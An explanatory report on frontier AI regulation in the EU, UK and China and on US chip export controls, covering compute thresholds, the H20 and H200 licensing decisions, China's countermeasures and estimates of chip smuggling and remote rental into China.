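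Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. The duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

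Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter resembles a scaling policy, since signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and agree to go ahead with developing, using or releasing a model only if it meets them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), xAI has signed only the safety chapter and Meta has signed nothing. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

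On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a company to correct a problem. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in an extreme case the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

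The Commission can block a model, but only from the European market. Developers do not need an EU licence before releasing a model, and the Commission cannot order an American company to stop a training run in Texas. The Act also would not clearly cover a model that a company used only for its own research in California. The threat of losing European customers can still influence how companies develop and use models outside Europe.

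In late August the Commission sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models, whom it has not named, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies, and Arab 48 stressed that a request is not in itself a finding of wrongdoing. Requiring companies to answer is a much weaker step than withdrawing a model.

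The Commission is still building its capacity to judge the answers. It added 38 people to its AI Office in the summer, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and is setting up secure environments where it can test models itself. Political pressure may also restrain it. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in February 2027.

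### Britain tests and China screens

Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced government testers of frontier models, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. It tests models by agreement with their developers. The government promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models but has not passed a law to do so.

The institute's influence comes from its expertise and its publications. A developer gets free, skilled testing and has a reason to fix whatever the institute finds. But nearly all the leading developers are American, so if the US government restricted what they could share with foreign governments before release, the British testers could lose much of their early access. This is why Conner's question about the unpublished American framework matters so much to them.

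Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that are open to the public and able to influence public opinion. The provider tests its own model and submits the results, and the internet regulator can withhold approval. The technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of the questions sampled from it. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of a set it should answer.

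China's filing rules create a working gate before release, with numerical pass marks that most company frameworks lack. But a model could pass and still be highly capable of hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so internal research isn't covered. China's official guidance has discussed weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

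### Why compute thresholds drift

Lawmakers use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But the figure becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous ability first appeared in late 2023 in a model that needed 10²⁶ operations, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a developer could reach the same ability with

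10²⁶/3*ᵗ* operations.

By late 2026 that would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to trigger the European presumption, let alone the Californian threshold. Yet companies that use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train an ordinary model, far behind the frontier, have to comply in Europe. No single threshold fixes both problems, because raising it would spare these companies but let more of the efficient, dangerous models through, and lowering it would do the opposite.

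Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to interpret. The European and Californian rules count it, so developers cannot avoid the rules just by moving work out of pretraining. But a developer could use 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and another 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, producing a model that is far better at hacking but still below the 10²⁵ threshold. The rules do not count the computing power a model later uses to work through a customer's hard problem.

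The June order centres on release to partners and the Chinese rules on release to the public, so neither restrains a model that only its developer uses. California does require reports on internal use, but they only inform the state of a risk, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop the work.

Compute is more useful for deciding which developers must run tests than for deciding which models are dangerous. California adds a revenue test, which exempts small companies but could miss a well-funded laboratory with no products. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would cover developers that train with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company wants regulators to review these figures at least once a year and eventually switch to capability thresholds. The NSA's benchmark is already a capability threshold, but it is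 secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

### The argument over light rules

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in March that 50 state regimes "threaten to stifle innovation" and put America's lead at risk, as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warns that large companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Light rules can also change faster. Officials prepared the June framework in about two months, while a statute that required a particular test could remain in force long after models had saturated that test.

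Critics of the June order doubt that companies will restrain themselves. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who says developers "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who says the order does almost nothing to protect Americans. Amodei wants mandatory tests and a government able to block a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The accusation has some merit because an established company can afford auditors more easily than a new rival, but rules limited to the largest developers would exempt most start-ups.

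The complaint about 50 different state regimes is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. States have passed very different rules on discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots for children, but New York largely copied California's approach to frontier models. A company can meet much of both laws with the same documents.

The most serious objection to government control is that officials could abuse it. Juan Londoño, also of the Cato Institute, told The Register that giving officials a say in who gets early access could let them punish companies they are in conflict with. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because, shortly before it announced Mythos Preview, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued. Officials already have this kind of discretion, under a framework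 that the public cannot read. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would give the government more formal power to block a model, but it would also give a company that had fallen out with the administration a basis for challenging a decision in court.

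## How do the chip export controls work, and how have they changed?

American officials had wide discretion over chip exports long before they used export law to suspend Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its rules without seeking comments first, and can put a new rule into effect the day it is published. Since October 2022, BIS has tightened the limits on AI chips several times, abandoned a worldwide version of them, reopened part of the Chinese market in return for a share of the proceeds, and then tightened the limits again.

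### When a chip needs a licence

The controls require sellers to get a licence, so they amount to a ban only when BIS refuses to grant one. BIS keeps a numbered list of restricted goods, in which entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. A seller needs a licence to send listed chips to any country in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China and, as part of it, Hong Kong. Since October 2023, the requirement has also covered sales to companies headquartered in those countries, even when the chips are delivered elsewhere, so Nvidia needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

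The controls also depend on the customer and the purpose. BIS maintains an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for a much wider range of American technology. In its first rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also restricted certain goods destined for supercomputers in China. It justified the rule by citing China's rapid progress in supercomputing and its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

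Officials review most applications under one of two standards. A presumption of denial means the seller should expect a refusal. In case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale and may well approve it. Much of the political fight since 2022 has been about which standard applies to which chip.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these.

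### How BIS measures a chip

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast at computing and fast at exchanging data with other chips. BIS scored computing speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The thresholds were a score of 4,800 and a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip before the H100, reached both, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400, kept the computing speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

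In October 2023 BIS removed the limit on data exchange, the one around which, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, Nvidia had designed its Chinese models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made computing speed sufficient by itself. The measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length.

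For the H100, which performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, this gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for data with many zeros, but the rule doesn't count it. TPP includes the bit length so that a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed of a different kind of operation. The H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so its TPP is the same for both.

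BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the aim was to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800. But the H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Each quarter would have the same density, which is far above the limit. Nvidia would have to cut the chip into ten parts to bring each part's TPP below 1,600, where the density limits stop applying, and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

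The rule has two tiers:

- **Top tier:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Second tier:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS said it extended the controls to chips below the old limit because they were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. The controls also depend on whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres, which leaves out some gaming chips, though not the most powerful.

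### A chip 32 points under the line

Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

296 × 8 ≈ 2,370,

or 2,368 before rounding, just 32 points below the second tier's limit of 2,400. The other way into that tier requires a density of 3.2. Nvidia built the H20 on the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its computing capacity switched off, which gives a density of about 2.9. On a chip smaller than about 740 square millimetres, the same performance would have crossed the line.

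TPP does not include memory performance, so it misses an advantage of the H20, which can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, against about 3,350 for the H100. This matters when running a finished model, because the chip has to read nearly all of the model to produce each token for a single user. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so the H20 can produce at most about 57 tokens per second for that user and the H100 about 48. In training, or when a chip serves many users at once, computing speed usually matters more, and the H100 computes up to 6.7 times faster. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than it restricted the use of finished models.

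### Memory and the machines that make chips

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Entry 3A090.c covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. It applies to memory sold separately, so it did not affect the H20, which was sold with its memory attached. BIS aimed the restriction at Chinese manufacturers, which could design processors but needed foreign memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

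The same package extended American control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment through two new foreign direct product rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

BIS has restricted chipmaking tools as well as chips since 2022. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains that, with few exceptions, the tools added in October 2023 are useful only for making logic chips with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or with transistors that rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. The United States cannot enforce these limits alone, because the most advanced machines for printing circuits come from ASML in the Netherlands.

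The controls on chipmaking tools are necessary because a ban on American chips gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market. Without limits on the tools, they could use the revenue to catch up. A Chinese company might also have its own design made abroad, so in January 2025 BIS tightened the rules for chip factories and packaging companies. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is approved or they can show otherwise.

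### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country. Close allies received generous exceptions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and BIS would continue to deny licences for China. The administration wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest training centres in the United States and allied countries.

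The rule would also have required a company to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the company had published them. This would have given the government a legal say in a decision that scaling policies left to the companies.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. A few days earlier, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and offend friendly countries by treating them as second-class. Industry and several of those countries had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

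BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. In the meantime, Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in neighbouring countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises BIS for discarding working controls before it had new ones ready.

The control on model weights disappeared for good when BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

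### The H20 for a share of the revenue

After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on China urged the White House to restrict the H20. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, citing the risk that the chip could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS used its power to inform a company that a particular product needs a licence, and left the thresholds unchanged, with the H20 still below them. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

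Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Donald Trump directly, and in July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences after all. Officials argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip, and that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology than on Huawei's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the decision to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets.

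In August the administration made sales of the newly permitted chips conditional on Nvidia and its competitor AMD giving the government 15 percent of the revenue. Critics objected that if a chip is too dangerous to sell, giving the Treasury a share of the revenue doesn't make it safer. They also pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The money hardly mattered, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

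### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent of the sales. He had met Chinese President Xi Jinping a few weeks before, and Huang had lobbied for months, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controls should change with technology and that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

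The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits closely fit the products Trump had named, since AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. The TPP figures in the table are calculated from each maker's published speeds.

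| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Sale to a customer in China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia H20** | 2,370 | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
| **Nvidia H100** | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| **Nvidia H200** | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| **AMD MI325X** | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| **Nvidia B200 (Blackwell)** | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

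The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and more than 40 percent more memory bandwidth. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times that of the H20 and more than three times the top-tier limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in 2023. BIS kept that limit and changed only how it reviews license applications.

To qualify, a seller must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from them. It also may not ship more than half as many units of a product to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The allowance grows only if Americans keep buying the older chip, so it should level off as they move to newer ones.

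The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. An independent US-based laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. Because the chips come from Taiwan, they must enter the United States before going to China, and the US government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. This probably also avoids the constitutional problem with taxing exports.

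Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200 for its data centre in another country, the presumption of denial still applies. This limit fits the testing conditions and the tariff, which depend on the chips passing through the United States, but it makes little sense if BIS is worried only about how much computing power Chinese companies can use.

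### What reached China in 2026

The administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data reported in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* (2026). Yet on 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

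Beijing was the main obstacle. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import the first H200s under its own case-by-case licences. The US was thought to allow each company as many as 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) cites Reuters reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

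Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips. This fits well with deliveries of 10,000 to each of several companies, but not with a sale of 600,000 in that quarter. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or they may have been sold at another time.

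On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether shipments would resume. Beijing's import limits and growing pressure in Congress are plausible causes. US licence policy alone does not explain the halt, because the administration still allowed the sales.

### China's counter-measures

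China has responded by restricting exports that the United States needs and refusing some products that the United States offers. The day after BIS announced the memory limits in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. These metals go into strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply.

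It went much further that October, after BIS had published its affiliates rule. The rule would extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, in total, by listed organisations. If one listed company held 30 percent of a supplier and another held 25 percent, the supplier would be covered. BIS wanted to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries.

China answered with rules modelled partly on American ones. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, or $1,000 of a $1 million machine. China would review licence applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

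Both governments backed down within weeks. Under a truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2026 the two sides agreed to extend the truce from November to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

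BIS has not withdrawn its argument that listed companies can evade the controls through subsidiaries, but it left the gap open because China could retaliate and do serious damage. The strictness of American controls therefore depends partly on which country needs the other's exports more, as well as on what the chips can do.

China first put serious pressure on its own companies over the H20. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling it, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and later withheld permission to import the H200 in large numbers. Beijing wants its technology companies to use domestic processors, even though the companies are short of computing power.

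### The rules in December 2026

BIS released the replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes to China. American companies there are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent Chinese companies computing power above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. It also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this change will immediately disrupt some designers in friendly countries such as Israel.

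Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) presents this as a sign of disagreement within the government. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

Trump personally pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, and the board did so on 23 November, saying senior officials had assured it there was no security risk. According to Head Topics, Trump and Vice-President JD Vance intervened partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that Trump owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, and that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused him of putting his own finances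 before national security. The White House says outside institutions manage Trump's investments and he cannot direct them.

Lawmakers of both parties responded by calling for the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop legally exported chips from being diverted to China. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Reinstated After Trump Intervention Amid China Export Battle* describes three bills. One would require companies to track their chips, another would give Congress authority over advanced chip exports, and a third would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each, so the bills would need many Republican votes if Trump opposed them.

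In early December, Nvidia could therefore still apply to sell the H20 and H200 to customers in China, though it had stopped shipping them. The administration has never approved Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips there. The affiliates rule remained suspended, and BIS was accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

### To sell or to deny

Huang argues that if American companies stay out of China, Chinese chipmakers will take their place. Those chipmakers would earn the money to improve their products, and developers would write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The administration adds that sales support American jobs, and that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. On this view, selling a well-chosen older chip can keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology without letting them catch up.

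Opponents answer that older chips still provide useful computing power. Critics of the H200 decision warned that it would boost China's military modernisation and erode the American lead in AI. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, opposes letting Beijing have advanced chips under any circumstances. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, American officials can do little to check whether it is training a shopping assistant or a tool for cyberattacks.

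Part of the disagreement is about whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose that for each H200 it imports, China buys fewer domestic chips, and that the chips it gives up have a fraction *x* of an H200's computing power. China's total then rises by

1 − *x*

of an H200 for every one sold. If Chinese manufacturers are short of customers, *x* could be large, and the lost revenue would also set back their next generation. If they can already sell every chip they make, *x* is close to zero and the imports simply add to the total. The limits on memory and tools are meant to keep Chinese output low, so the better they work, the weaker the case for selling chips becomes. Huang's point about software is less affected, because developers who can get Nvidia's chips have less reason to learn Huawei's systems even when both are scarce.

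The commercial argument also depends on how scarce the chips are. After the November rule, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Kress replied that demand elsewhere was so strong that the rule would not reduce the company's total revenue. If she is right, Nvidia can sell those chips to other customers, and withholding them from China costs the United States little for now.

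Beijing's conduct gives each side some support. By holding back 600,000 chips that its companies could use, it has shown that it will pursue independence even when Washington offers to sell, so the offer is unlikely to keep China dependent for long. But Beijing is probably keeping the chips out because it thinks they would hurt Chinese manufacturers, as Huang has been saying.

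## How much do the chip controls leak, and whom do they slow?

While hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s sat in Hong Kong, four Chinese developers had released models with traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never approved for sale in China. A Chinese developer that can't buy the chips it wants can use smuggled ones, rent chips abroad, use chips it already has or turn to Huawei. It can also copy models that American developers have already trained, which takes far fewer chips. Export law can block some of these routes much more easily than others.

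### Smuggling

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year, and thought an acceptable number would be in the tens or hundreds (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the central estimate, smuggling supplied about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

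Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best estimate for the period since then. It estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In this unit, a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. The central estimate is roughly what xAI owned at the time.

Epoch AI estimated diversion in two ways. On the export side, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, discounted them for error, and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each might handle and got about 700,000. Both estimates depend on guesses about trade that nobody has seen, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. The share of diversion that had come to light, for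 example, could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversion. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and two associates. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers as if for its own use. A shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors, and one defendant used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies before a government inspection.

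That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. The third man is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

The evidence in the other large case is much weaker. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may or may not be in China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Singapore investigated Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive, and found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime.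 Without Megaspeed's chips, the alleged diversion falls from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

Dollar figures in these cases can also overstate how many chips reached China. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China.

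Smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. CNAS calculated that three reported deals had probably earned the smugglers more than twice what BIS spends on enforcing export controls in a year. In a statement quoted in WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), Nvidia describes enforcement as effective and calls diversion "a losing proposition" because it does not service smuggled systems. The prices suggest otherwise, and buyers evidently manage without Nvidia's help. The prosecutions may still have reduced the flow since 2025 by breaking up some of the largest operations.

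### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often use the same chips legally by renting them over the internet from data centres abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. In November 2025 a press investigation found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access this way to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian company's data centre in Jakarta. Together they compute about as fast as 5,200 H100s.

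There is no reliable estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its totals. But a model's weights can hold evidence of the type of chip used to train it. Before training, a program fills the weights with random-looking numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, while its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Some of the starting numbers survive training almost unchanged, so anyone who can download the weights can look for the pattern.

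UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, found a Blackwell pattern in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). For one DeepSeek model, the group ran the procedure on a real Blackwell chip and reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers it had selected, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

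This is strong evidence that a Blackwell chip generated the model's starting weights, but weaker evidence that Blackwell chips trained it, because a developer can start on one system and move to another. It doesn't show where the chips were, and the developer could have rented them rather than used smuggled ones. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points to a deal between Tencent and Oracle, an American cloud provider, as a sign that such rentals were permitted. Outside checks on the study are limited so far. If the study is right, access to the best chips is uneven, because the newest models it examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still had the older Hopper pattern.

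The November rule on remote access should close part of this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already exceed the rule's limit for Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. That period ends on 17 February 2027. The Jakarta cluster is about seven times over the limit.

But the limit, about 750 H100s, still leaves room for useful work. DeepSeek's V3 model, which drew wide attention when it appeared in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. A data centre exactly at the limit could repeat that run in

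2,800,000 / (750 × 24) ≈ 156 days.

V3 is far behind the frontier now, but a developer could do a lot of research and fine-tuning on a cluster of that size. Buyers may also get around the rule by buying inside the United States, where a sale to a local company is not an export. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

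### Old stock and Chinese factories

V3 also shows the value of buying early. Nvidia could legally sell H800s in China until October 2023, and the ban on new sales did not affect the chips already there. Similarly, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the restriction of April 2025, with the combined computing speed of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. A stockpile's share of the world's computing power shrinks as other countries add chips. If the rest of the world doubles its computing power every year, a stockpile that makes up 10 percent of the world's total today will make up about 5 percent in a year.

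China wants to make its own chips in the longer run, and Huawei is its leading designer. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. Huawei has probably expanded since. Even if each chip had matched an H100, a year's output would have been less than half of what smugglers brought into China in 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

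Huawei's output depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. Press reports in early 2025 put its yield at about 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year before. Doubling the yield doubles production without new machines. The other constraint on output is the American limits on high-bandwidth memory. CNAS's count of Huawei's supply also includes some processors that TSMC made in Taiwan.

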